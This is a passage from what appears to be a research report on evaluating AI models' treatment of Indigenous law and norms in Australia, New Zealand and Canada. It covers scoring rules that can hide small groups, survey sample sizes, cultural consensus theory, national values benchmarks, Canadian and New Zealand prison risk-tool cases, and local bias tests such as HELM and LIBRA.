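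Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a less numerical approach. Under it, Claude should act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, avoid flattening the world's diversity, and respect existing institutions and ways of life. Claude should also weigh the rule of law and legitimate authority, among many other values. Both a hapū's authority over its dead and an executor's could come under several of these headings.

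Neither document ranks state law against Indigenous law, so a model has to work out the answer from general principles. Both companies revise their documents, so an evaluator should check the version that applied when the developer released the model.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what models do without a specific rule. The team wrote 144 scenarios with the help of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In each, a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the sake of something else, such as public safety. The team translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages and gave them to eleven leading models. GPT-4.1 also scored the written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

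All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They were also more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and more accepting when the government cited a natural disaster. Some models gave noticeably different results when they had to pick a number than when they wrote a paragraph. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question about a conflict of laws may therefore be a poor guide to what it tells a user in conversation.

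Samway and colleagues then told the models to defend either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two instructions, out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 scored 2.27 with no instruction and almost 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 with that same instruction. A company building a product on a model could move the model's answers this far with one sentence, so evaluators should test conflict questions with the instructions that real products use.

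The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The scoring was also rough. Two people who rated 100 of the answers gave the same score 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

The biggest limitation for conflicts of law is that the government is always the one restricting rights in the scenarios, so the results can't show whether a model would judge a First Nation more strictly or more leniently for doing the same. An evaluator could test this by writing each scenario twice. For example, one version could have a town council that requires its members to live in the town, and the other a self-governing First Nation that requires its council members to live on its land. Different answers wouldn't prove bias, because section 25 protects only the First Nation's rule. But a model that condemned the First Nation's rule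 and accepted the town's would be wrong, because it would be treating the protected rule more strictly than the unprotected one.

### Marking an answer to a real conflict

No single one of the five rules works for every question, but an evaluator can combine them. If the user has named a law and the decision affects nobody else, the model should simply answer under that law. If the decision binds other people and the two laws conflict, a good answer would do the following:

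- explain what each law requires, and name the people whose law it is
- point out any action that would satisfy both
- say what the courts or police can enforce, and what relatives are likely to expect
- name someone who can help settle the dispute in the time available
- leave the choice between the laws to the people involved.

As an exception to the last point, if Clarke asks who would win in court, the model should tell her that she probably would, and why. The model can predict a judgment without endorsing it, and withholding the prediction would put her at a disadvantage against anyone with a lawyer.

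Evaluators can test for fairness by writing two prompts about the same dispute with identical facts, one from the executor and one from the dead man's sister. The advice can differ, since the two women have different options, but the account of each law should be the same. A model fails if its answer to the executor describes tikanga as merely a preference and its answer to the sister describes it as binding law. It also fails if it agrees with whoever is asking. Evaluators would miss this if they used only one side's question.

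## How to score a model against several groups at once

Evaluators usually average the marks for a model's answers into one score for the whole country. That score can look excellent even if the model is badly wrong about an Indigenous people, because a small group has little effect on a national average.

### How an average hides a small group

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a population's answers as a mixture of its groups' answers. For $k$ groups, the mixture is

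$$p(a) = s_1\,p_1(a) + s_2\,p_2(a) + \dots + s_k\,p_k(a)$$

$p(a)$ is the share of the whole population that chooses answer $a$ to a question, and $p_1(a)$ to $p_k(a)$ are the shares within each of the $k$ groups. Each group's weight $s$ is its share of the population. Every person must belong to exactly one group.

Suppose that 80% of the majority and 20% of an Indigenous group choose answer A, and a model gives A 80% of the time. If the group is 4% of the population, the national share for A is

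$$0.96 \times 0.80 + 0.04 \times 0.20 = 0.776$$

and the model is off by 2.4 points. If the group is 17.8% of the population, as Māori are, the national share is 69.3% and the model is off by 10.7 points. In both countries it is off by 60 points for the Indigenous group itself.

When a model matches the majority exactly, its national error equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the smaller group's share. An evaluator who tolerates errors of up to 5 points would pass this model in the first country and fail it in the second, although it serves both Indigenous groups equally badly. Tuning the model to the national figure hardly helps. If it gave A 77.6% of the time, its national error in the first country would be zero, but it would still miss the small group by 57.6 points.

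Errors for different groups can also cancel out in a national average. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two figures. The national average is 50% for both the people and the model, so the national error is zero, but the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

A model can leave out a small group's answer entirely and still score well against the national distribution. If everyone in a group that makes up 4% of the population gives an answer that nobody else gives, and the model never gives it, the distance between the model's and the population's national distributions may be only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for answers that people give and the model doesn't.

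Another check compares the model's gap between groups with the real gap. In the first example the real gap is 60 points and the model's gap is zero, because it answers everyone alike. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) applies this kind of check to 90 societies. It compares survey ratings of how acceptable people find 150 everyday situations with four models' estimates of those ratings. The estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The study treats each society as a whole, so it can't show whether models also understate differences within a country.

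### Too few respondents

The obvious remedy is to score the model against each group separately, but that takes enough survey answers from each group. Allowing for people the census missed, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are about 3.8% of Australia's population. A random sample of 1,800 Australians would include about 68 of them, or somewhat fewer if it covered only adults, since the Indigenous population is young. On a question that divides the group evenly, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

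$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{68}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 points either way. That is precise enough to expose a 60-point error. But if the survey puts the group's support at 50%, and two models put it at 45% and 58%, nobody can tell which model is closer to the truth.

All 68 Indigenous respondents are also in a single category. A nation with a tenth of the Indigenous population would have about seven respondents and a margin of error of roughly 37 percentage points. Even for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people as a whole, a margin of 5 points requires about 384 respondents, and a random survey would need about 10,000 Australians to include that many.

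Small samples also make models look worse than they are. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the Indigenous group and the majority each split evenly on a question. Chance alone would make it appear off by an average of about 5 points against the 68 Indigenous respondents and about 1 point against the other 1,732. A four-point difference in the model's error between the groups may therefore be only noise.

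The World Values Survey, which supplies the human answers for many alignment tests, falls far short of a random sample in Australia. The data file for the 2018 Australian survey (World Values Survey, 2023) lists only 4 of 1,813 respondents as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Each person has just one ethnic code, so some Aboriginal respondents may be among the 1,390 coded "Australian (English speaking)", but an evaluator can't identify them. Giving the four extra weight wouldn't help, because each would have to stand for about 17 people.

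For the Australian part of WVS-7, researchers sampled addresses, contacted adults in private households mainly by mail, and had them answer online or on paper (World Values Survey, *WVS team in Australia releases WVS-7 analytical report*, 2018). In most countries in that round, researchers interviewed people at home. Lethborg (2018), in *Australian Values Study Methodology*, explained that a representative face-to-face sample would be extremely expensive in Australia because of the country's geography. A mail survey probably reaches few people in remote communities, where many Aboriginal people live by their own law.

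In Canada's 2020 file, World Values Survey (2023) lists 44 of 4,018 respondents, or 1.1%, under "Aboriginal / First Nations", although Indigenous people are 5.0% of the population. Inuit and Métis have no separate code. Even if those 44 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

*Keeping New Zealand in the World Values Survey, 1985-2019* (Perry and Yeung, 2021) describes how New Zealand's researchers drew names from the electoral roll, which identifies Māori voters, and deliberately included extra Māori. They also added questions about the Treaty of Waitangi that the international questionnaire lacks. In 2019 they received 1,059 completed questionnaires, a response rate of about 28%.

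The extra names compensate for a lower response rate among Māori. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) records that in the 2011 survey, Māori were about 13.6% of the roll, 22.5% of the people selected and 16.3% of those who replied. If their share of replies was similar in 2019, about 170 Māori took part, which gives a margin of error of between 7 and 8 points. That is adequate for Māori as a whole but not for a single iwi. Perry and Yeung did this without any funding for salaries, though the Māori identifier on the roll helped them.

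Larger surveys reduce the margin of error for each group. The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study reports 1,978 Māori respondents, enough for a margin of about 2 points. An iwi that made up a twentieth of them would have about 100 respondents and a margin of 10 points. In Canada, Environics Institute's *Canadian Perspectives on Multiculturalism and Diversity* (2026) surveyed 6,818 adults online and recruited extra Indigenous respondents to report their answers separately. Researchers give the extra respondents less weight in the national figure so that oversampling doesn't distort it.

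Statisticians can also use partial pooling, which makes a small group's estimate more stable by moving it towards a larger group's. Suppose support for a proposal is 20% among seven people from one Indigenous nation and 78% across the country, and the method gives the seven a quarter of the weight. The estimate for their nation becomes about 64%, which mostly reflects other people's views. Pooling the nation with its Indigenous neighbours distorts the estimate less, but assumes that the neighbours are alike. Wu and Bodhwani accept pooling only if researchers make such assumptions explicit.

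### Cultural consensus theory

Averages discard information about who agrees with whom. Cultural consensus theory, which Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in anthropology in 1986, uses that information. It assumes that people who know their culture well tend to agree with one another, so an anthropologist who doesn't know a community's answers can still estimate them.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply the theory to language models. Their calculation has five steps:

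1. Put the answers in a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two respondents' answers. These correlations form the agreement matrix.
3. Split the matrix into separate patterns of agreement. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for, and an eigenvector, which shows how closely each respondent follows it.
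4. Give each respondent a competence score based on the strongest pattern.
5. Estimate the consensus answer to each question by averaging everyone's answers, weighted by competence.

The competence score of respondent $n$ is

$$c_n = \frac{|v_n|}{Q_{99}}$$

where $v_n$ is that person's entry in the first eigenvector and $Q_{99}$ is the 99th percentile of all the entries' sizes, so the closest followers score about 1. The strength of the consensus is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of them all.

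In an invented example, 96 of 100 people are from the majority and 4 are from an Indigenous people. Any two members of the same group correlate at 0.6, and members of different groups don't correlate at all. The largest eigenvalue is $1 + 95 \times 0.6 = 58$, and its pattern involves only the majority. The next is $1 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.8$, and its pattern involves only the Indigenous group. Everyone in the majority gets a competence of 1. The four Indigenous people agree with one another just as strongly but get 0, so their answers have no effect on the consensus.

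Anthropologists check whether their respondents share one culture. A common rule of thumb is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. In the example it is about 21 times as large, so the data pass. The check would fail only once the small group made up 25 of the 100 people. The check could therefore miss a distinct Indigenous pattern in a national sample from any of the three countries.

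Pothugunta and Lalor warn that high competence means agreement with the majority pattern and shouldn't count as better cultural knowledge. They used World Values Survey answers in 12 domains from ten countries, none of them Australia, New Zealand or Canada. They used an index of ethnic diversity to class Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as single-culture countries, and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as multicultural. Ten models answered six versions of each prompt.

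When the researchers analysed models and people together, human respondents had the highest competence in five domains, including happiness, migration and social trust. Some models scored higher than people in other domains. The researchers then calculated the models' consensus and the human consensus separately and found three kinds of result:

- On corruption, the two consensus answers matched on 80% of questions in the multicultural countries and 88% in the others, but the models agreed among themselves more than people did.
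- On science and technology, the models also agreed among themselves more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 36% and 48% of questions.
- On happiness in the single-culture countries, the match was 36% and the models agreed among themselves much less than people did.

Some of the agreement among models may come from the study's design. Five of the ten models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and each model contributed six sets of answers, so the 60 sets were far from independent. Several of the models are also well behind current ones. Comparing the strength of agreement as well as the answers is still useful, because an average may not reveal that a model has presented a divided people as unanimous.

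Evaluators in the three countries could apply the method to one people at a time, so that competence would mean agreement with that people's own pattern of answers. Even then, the method would work best for widely shared norms. An elder who knows a rule that most members never learned would get a low competence score for giving answers that differ from those of most members.

### National benchmarks and the values they drop

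A group can lose its influence when designers choose which values to test, before anyone scores a model. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a test of Sri Lankan values from a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They began with 51 candidate values and kept the 40 that more than half of their 205 respondents endorsed. They argue that this threshold removes niche values, while a stricter one, such as two-thirds, might remove values that are widespread but vary between regions, religions or ethnic groups.

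The same rule would give a small Indigenous people almost no say. If every member of a 4% group endorses a value, it passes with the support of about 48% of everyone else, and if every member rejects it, it needs 52%. The group's unanimous opinion changes the required share by only four points. For a group of 17.8%, the required share falls from 61% if all members reject the value to 39% if all endorse it, so the group has real influence but is far from deciding the outcome. Muthugala and colleagues don't present their 40 values as a complete list. With 205 respondents, the 95% margin of error is also about 7 points, so values near the threshold could have fallen on either side of it.

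Another national test avoids declaring a single right answer but still favours the majority. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,834 dilemmas based on Indonesian news and classified by Pancasila, the country's five founding principles. Five Indonesians answered each dilemma, and a model's score is the share of them who chose the same option it did. If three chose one option and two chose another, a model scores 0.6 for choosing the first and 0.4 for choosing the second, so the best strategy is always to pick the most popular option. The leading models did so about 72% of the time and scored about 0.50. Judging by the study's normalised scores, the maximum possible was about 0.62, because the respondents disagreed so much.

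Researchers can instead collect answers by region. For the INDICA test, described in *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions 611 questions about everyday customs. A region got an official answer only if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an official answer to 132 questions, and their answers matched on 52 of those (39.4%). For example, when asked about gifts for new parents, people in the north said jewellery, people in the south said bangles, and people in the east and west said clothes.

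The eight models tested gave fully correct answers to 13.4% to 20.9% of the questions that named a region, though most of their other answers were partly right. When the question named no region, they chose answers from central and northern India 30 to 40% more often than they would by chance. A single score for India would not have shown this preference.

The samples are very small, though. If 60% of a region follows a custom, the chance that at least four of five people name it is only about one in three. The team also counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, which lowers the agreement between regions. Grouping people by region can hide differences between peoples. India's Adivasi, or tribal, peoples live in several of these regions, and if one of the five respondents were Adivasi, the other four could outvote that person under the four-out-of-five rule.

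Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, kept each person's answers instead of merging them into one profile. A later evaluator can therefore regroup the answers, provided the participants agreed to that. The researchers recruited more than 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, spread across ages, genders and either regions or ethnic groups. When they left out some subgroups, their estimates of a culture's values shifted. Participants chose situations to respond to from a prepared set, based on which they found realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. The researchers don't claim to represent whole nations.

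Wu and Bodhwani searched for work that states both what a pluralistic model should do and whose answers it should match. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 did both using data from real people.

| Goal for the model | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton (cover the range of views) | 4 | None | None |
| Steerable (follow a stated view) | None | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional (match how common views are) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

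The steerable cell is empty partly because of how the papers were sorted. The two empty Overton cells matter more in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. None of the qualifying studies had tested whether a model covers the range of answers that members of a particular group consider reasonable, so evaluators have no established way to test this for a hapū.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest putting the same contested question to several well-sampled groups and recording which answers each group finds relevant or defensible. An evaluator could then calculate coverage, the share of a group's answers that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's answers that the group supports. Suppose members of a hapū find three answers to a burial question defensible. A model that gives four answers, including two of those three, has a coverage of two-thirds and a validity of one-half. If a model lists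 many more answers to raise its coverage, its validity falls when the group doesn't support the additions.

### Choosing between two models

Even with good data for every group, the choice of scoring rule can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model X scores 0.95 for the majority and 0.40 for an Indigenous group, while model Y scores 0.85 and 0.75.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
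|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by population, 4% group | 0.928 | 0.846 | X |
| Average weighted by population, 17.8% group | 0.852 | 0.832 | X |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.675 | 0.800 | Y |
| Worst group's score | 0.40 | 0.75 | Y |

The weighted average favours X until the Indigenous group reaches about 22% of the population. The national Indigenous share is below that in all three countries, so the average favours X even in New Zealand.

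That choice is defensible. Among 100 typical users in the first country, switching from X to Y lowers the score by 0.10 for 96 people and raises it by 0.35 for four, so the total loss is nearly seven times the total gain. But this comparison is valid only if each point lost between 0.95 and 0.85 matters as much as each point lost between 0.75 and 0.40. That isn't true if 0.85 means slightly clumsy advice and 0.40 means advice that could ruin a funeral. Population shares may also be the wrong weights. If nine in ten users of a Māori health provider's chatbot are Māori, weighting by users gives Y a score of 0.76 and X only 0.455.

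Giving each group equal weight protects small groups, but Indigenous people's total weight then depends on how the evaluator divides the population. With one majority group and one Indigenous group, Indigenous people have half the weight. If a Canadian evaluator counts First Nations, Inuit and Métis as separate groups, the three together have three-quarters.

The worst-group score ranks models by how well they serve the group they serve least well. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. Under this score, a model can rank higher because it serves the worst-off group slightly better, even if it serves another group much worse. For example, a third model that scored 0.76 for both groups would beat Y, although the majority's score would be 0.09 lower and the Indigenous group's only 0.01 higher.

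The rule is also sensitive to noise. Suppose an evaluator compares a model with ten groups of 20 respondents each, on a question that divides every group evenly. Even a perfect model would typically appear about 20 percentage points off for its worst group. Evaluators who use the rule should set a minimum sample size and report the margin of error, but the smallest peoples, who may need the rule most, are the first to fall below that minimum.

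Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, helps explain why none of these rules is simply correct. Suppose three groups each get one vote on three models. The first group ranks them X, Y, Z from best to worst, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two groups prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every model loses to another. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of modest conditions, including that no single voter dictates the result.

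Scores avoid Arrow's result because they contain more information than rankings. But as the economist Amartya Sen emphasised, comparing the worst-off requires levels of welfare to mean the same thing for different people, and test scores often don't mean the same thing for different groups. If one group's questions have two options and another's have five, a model that guesses will average 0.50 on the first set and 0.20 on the second. The same problem arises if one group's questions are harder, and an evaluator can't easily remove it when each people writes its own questions.

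Evaluators can also publish each group's score without a total. X would show scores of 0.95 and 0.40, Y would show 0.85 and 0.75, and a hospital could choose based on which groups its patients belong to. Wu and Bodhwani want any subgroup result to come with the number of respondents and a measure of uncertainty. But someone still has to choose a model. Buyers and journalists will probably calculate their own average, most likely a simple or population-weighted one, and a developer can advertise whichever score looks best. Separate scores are still the best default because a reader can calculate any average from them but can't recover them from an average.

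### A pass from the rights-holder

Some failures are serious enough that good answers elsewhere shouldn't make up for them. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum lets a high score on one value hide a serious violation of another, and that some requirements should be hard limits. For example, a model could answer 39 of a hapū's 40 burial questions perfectly and reveal a restricted ceremony in its answer to the last. It would score 97.5%, but the hapū might well consider it unfit for use.

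An evaluator could therefore have the rights-holder, here the hapū, read the model's answers about burial and decide whether the model is acceptable on that subject. Without the hapū's approval, the evaluator could not report a pass on burial, whatever the model's other scores.

The most practical objection is that many vetoes can block almost any model. If 20 peoples judge a model independently and each has a 90% chance of passing it, the chance that all of them do is only 12%. The solution is to have each people pass or fail the model only on its own subject. If one hapū fails the model on questions about its burials, the developer could have the model refer those questions to the hapū and leave the rest of the product unchanged.

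A refusal can also leave people worse off, because members of a hapū that rejects a flawed new model may go on using an older one that is worse. The hapū should be able to see the old model's answers too, and to grant a pass with conditions or for a limited time. A developer with a launch date may also pressure the hapū by offering money for quick approval. Written reasons and a record of payments would make such pressure easier to detect, though a hapū may have good grounds for keeping some reasons private.

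Sen found a deeper difficulty in 1970. Giving people the final say over their own affairs can conflict with something that everyone wants. For example, two peoples, North and South, might be choosing between three versions of a chatbot. One covers North's burial customs, one covers South's, and one covers neither. North most prefers the version that covers neither, but it would rather have its own customs covered than South's because it has staff to check the answers. South would rather have either people's customs covered than neither, and it also prefers the version that covers North's.

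North and South each have the final say on their own customs. North prefers "neither" to "North's", and South prefers "South's" to "neither", so both of those rankings stand. But both peoples prefer "North's" to "South's", so whichever version the evaluator picks, another beats it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights remove some options before anyone ranks outcomes, and aren't part of the ranking. On this view, North rules out coverage of its customs, South allows coverage of its own, and the chatbot covers South's. Both peoples would rather it covered North's, but they can negotiate a change. This is a good reason to make the pass a condition that a model must meet before scoring, rather than a very heavy weight in the total. The conflict should also be rare, because it arises only when peoples care how a chatbot treats each other's customs.

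### What a scoring rule can't decide

Every rule for combining scores starts from a list of groups and a set of reference answers. Switching from the weighted average to the worst-group score can raise an Indigenous people's influence on the result from 4% to 100%, but both rules treat its members' answers as opinions for the model to match. Changing the rule doesn't show whether the people is an opinion group or a separate authority over the norm.

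Suppose a hapū's experts say that the wider family decides on a burial, but 70% of its members say in a survey that they would leave the decision to the spouse. If the hapū is an opinion group, the model's main answer should be that the spouse decides. If the hapū is a separate authority, the experts' statement remains the correct account of its tikanga until the hapū changes that tikanga by its own process, and the survey is evidence that a change may be coming. The facts are the same on both readings, so better data wouldn't show which one is right.

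The mixture formula can treat a group as either an opinion group or an authority. An opinion group's weight is its share of the population. On questions about an authority's own law, an evaluator could give that authority a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, and replace the survey result with the answer of those entitled to state that law. But the formula does not determine which questions fall under whose authority. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

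Voting can't settle the matter either. A group can't decide by majority vote who may vote, because it would first need to know who may vote on that question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. For example, letting all New Zealanders vote on whether a hapū has authority over its burials assumes that the decision belongs to all of them, while letting only the hapū vote assumes that it belongs to the hapū.

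Evaluators have to decide whether each question is an opinion item or an authority item, drawing on treaties, law and the Indigenous people's own account of its authority, and they should publish each decision. A question about whether chatbots should be polite to elders can be an opinion item, while a question about who may lead a ceremony is probably an authority item. Where the people and the state disagree about the classification, the evaluator can score the question both ways. If the top-scoring model changes with the classification, buyers need to know that the ranking depends on a political judgment about who has authority.

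## What tests of existing systems have found

A test of an AI system that Indigenous people use could measure how well it handles their language, whether it stereotypes them, or whether its answers fit their norms. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers in Auckland, Hamilton and Perth and at Microsoft published tests of language skill and stereotyping. None of this work covered whether answers fit customary norms, such as a hapū's rules about burial. The results are still useful, partly because they show how badly a test designed for another country can fail.

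Courts and tribunals met that problem long before chatbots, in disputes over how prison services score Indigenous prisoners.

### Prison scores in Canada and New Zealand

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One of them, Static-99, estimates the probability that a man will commit another sexual or violent offence. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Officials had considered some of his results when they set Ewert's security level, decided whether to recommend parole and refused him escorted leave.

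The psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but couldn't say whether the difference was trivial or serious. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that he didn't need to show this. A statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners as accurate as possible. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and could have researched it, but hadn't. The majority declared that the service had breached the statute.

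The same judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Ewert therefore does not prove that the tools were biased. The other two judges thought the statute required the service only to keep accurate records of the scores, and would have dismissed the appeal.

The statute doesn't apply to AI companies, but the majority's reasoning is useful to evaluators. If a developer has checked a chatbot only against the answers of a national majority, nobody knows how well it serves a Métis user. That is reason enough to test it, even if nobody has yet shown that it does harm.

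Correctional Service Canada has since published figures for another tool, the Criminal Risk Index, which was not one of the five tools at issue in Ewert. The figures cover 24,972 men, 4,850 of them Indigenous, and show how many reoffended within three years.

| Score on the index | Indigenous men who reoffended | Non-Indigenous men who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 12% | 5% |
| 8 to 13 | 18% | 13% |
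| 14 to 17 | 28% | 21% |
| 18 to 21 | 34% | 28% |
| 22 or more | 42% | 35% |

If one man who reoffended and one who didn't are picked at random, the chance that the first has the higher score is about 64% when both are Indigenous and 69% when neither is. Guessing would give 50%. The prison service describes the index's predictive validity as excellent for both groups, which seems generous. The table also shows that Indigenous and non-Indigenous men with the same score reoffended at different rates. Among all men with the lowest scores, 6% reoffended, which is half the rate for Indigenous men with those scores. An official who applied the overall figure to an Indigenous man would therefore underestimate his risk. This is the opposite of the error Ewert feared, although recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police watch.

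The research is still going on. In its 2023–24 annual report, the prison ombudsman recommended that the Correctional Service of Canada communicate its progress on assessment tools, according to the service's *CSC Research Progress Overview*. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools*, published in the journal Race and Justice in February 2026, examines two tools used on Indigenous and non-Indigenous men in Quebec's prisons.

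New Zealand's dispute began in 2002, when Tom Hemopo, a probation officer of Ngāti Kahungunu, brought a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal about two tools. One of them, RoC*RoI, uses a person's criminal record to calculate how likely they are to be convicted and imprisoned again within five years. The Department of Corrections and the University of Canterbury developed it in 1995, and staff began using it generally in 2001, according to the department's *Assessing risk of re-offending*. The NZ Herald reported that the tool, as introduced, automatically gave Māori offenders a higher score than non-Māori with a similar background and crime. The department removed the effect of ethnicity on the score before the Tribunal heard the claim in December 2004.

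The other tool, Māori Culture-Related Needs (MaCRNs), was an assessment only for offenders who identified as Māori, meant to find out which programmes might help them stop offending. Hemopo argued that it treated good things about Māori culture and family as causes of crime.

The Tribunal reported in October 2005, and Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005) includes its summary. It found no evidence that RoC*RoI harmed any Māori individual or group. It couldn't tell whether MaCRNs had caused harm, because there was no reliable way to measure the tool's effects, but it thought the tool was unlikely to have led to longer sentences. It found that the department had breached the Treaty of Waitangi by developing MaCRNs without consulting Māori communities and by the way it monitored the tool. Because Hemopo had not proved harm, the Tribunal recommended no remedy, but it considered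 an independent evaluation urgent.

A first investigation followed in June 2007. The department's *2.4 Post-sentencing processes* reports that MaCRNs seemed to motivate some offenders but wasn't working well in practice, because an assessment didn't necessarily lead to further action. RoC*RoI lasted longer than MaCRNs. The department later recalibrated it, and its *OPC dashboard August 2025* (2025) lists a "RoC*RoI review" among its current work. Hemopo also brought a second claim, about reoffending in general. Vine's *Waitangi Tribunal* reports that, after an inquiry in 2016, the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached its Treaty obligations.

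MaCRNs is the more useful precedent for AI evaluators. Its designers recognised that a general assessment might not suit Māori and made a separate one for them, which the Tribunal called groundbreaking. But they made it without involving Māori communities, and several years later nobody could say whether it had helped or harmed anyone. An AI company that writes its own "Māori values" test could easily end up in the same position.

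### When a bias score of zero means nothing

The first language-model study from New Zealand tested bias measures developed overseas. For *Debiasing large language models*, Yogarajan, Dobbie and Keegan (2024) wrote 48 sentence openings about European, Asian, Pacific and Māori New Zealanders, such as "The Māori person was thought of as". Twelve models released between 2019 and 2023 completed each opening, producing 576 sentences.

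The team scored 576 sentences written by language models, using the bias measure from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. The measure counts the words associated with each ethnic group in a model's output and compares those counts with an equal split. 574 of the sentences got a perfect score of zero, including one by OpenAI's DaVinci-002 that described a Pacific person as "a savage, a cannibal". One of the two sentences with a worse score only said that a Māori person was known as *tangata whenua*, a term for the people of the land.

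HELM's word lists mostly cover American and European groups, so the measure usually had nothing to count. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models were almost free of bias.

People's judgments confirm that the zeros were misleading. The team also had 101 sentences by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on which three annotators agreed. They judged 41 to be negative about the person described, but HELM's measure gave all 101 a zero. Llama-safeguard, a filter for unsafe text, passed 100 of them and flagged only a sentence that called a white New Zealander racist and homophobic. The filter is meant to catch things like hate and criminal planning, not every unflattering sentence, and it did flag the sentence about cannibals.

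Two tools for detecting toxic language agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.021 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A tool that rates how favourably a text describes someone agreed moderately well with the annotators, at 0.675. But the 101 sentences were easier to rate than the original 285, because the team had dropped every sentence on which the annotators disagreed.

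Yogarajan and colleagues provide much better evidence about the measures than about the models. They tested for stereotyping, and all twelve models are out of date. Their study still shows why anyone planning a similar test should first check whether a measure flags a few sentences that local people find offensive.

### LIBRA: stereotypes and local words

Another Auckland group tried to build a bias test from the language used in New Zealand. In *LIBRA*, Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) collected 367,384 news articles and broadcast transcripts from local media. They used software to find sentences about particular social groups and turned these into 167,712 test cases.

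Each case has three versions of a sentence. The first is the original, which the researchers treat as the stereotype. The second replaces the group with another, for example "man" with "woman", and the third inserts an unrelated word. A good model should assign the third version a low probability and should not favor either of the first two overall.

LIBRA also tests whether a model recognises local words. The researchers ask the model what a word means in a given sentence and compare the reply with the official definition. If the model doesn't recognise a word, its responses show little about how it treats the people who use that word. The researchers' example is *karani*, a Māori word for grandmother. Given "My karani", Meta's Llama 3 continued the text as if a karani were a 3D-printed model or a car, and GPT-2 as if it were iced coffee.

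The final score combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{EiCAT} = L\,\big[\,b\,(1-J) + (1-b)\,b\,\big]$$

Here $L$ measures how often the model ranks a sensible sentence above an unrelated one, $J$ is its bias, and $b$ is the share of local words it interprets correctly. The formula uses $b$ twice, both as a result and as the weight given to bias. It simplifies to $L\,b\,(2 - J - b)$, so a model that interprets no local words correctly scores 0 even if it has no bias.

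The table gives the results for four of the models as percentages. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows what each model would have scored with no bias.

| Model | Sensible sentences ($L$) | Bias ($J$) | Local words ($b$) | EiCAT | EiCAT with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 96.7 | 47.3 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 97.5 | 39.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 58.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
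| Llama 3 (8B) | 77.5 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 10.9 |

Llama 3 had the best score, although it understood only about one local word in fourteen. Removing all its bias would add just 0.2 points, while knowing three times as many local words would raise its score to about 30. For these models, then, EiCAT is mainly a vocabulary test. (The bias figures for BERT and RoBERTa aren't comparable with the others, because those models process text differently.)

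The bias figure, $J$, can miss strong preferences when they run in opposite directions. Pang and colleagues put the likelihoods of all the original sentences into one distribution and those of all the altered sentences into another, then measure the distance between the two. If a model strongly prefers the original in one case and the altered version in another, the two distributions can be identical, which makes $J$ zero. Errors for different groups can cancel out in a national average in much the same way.

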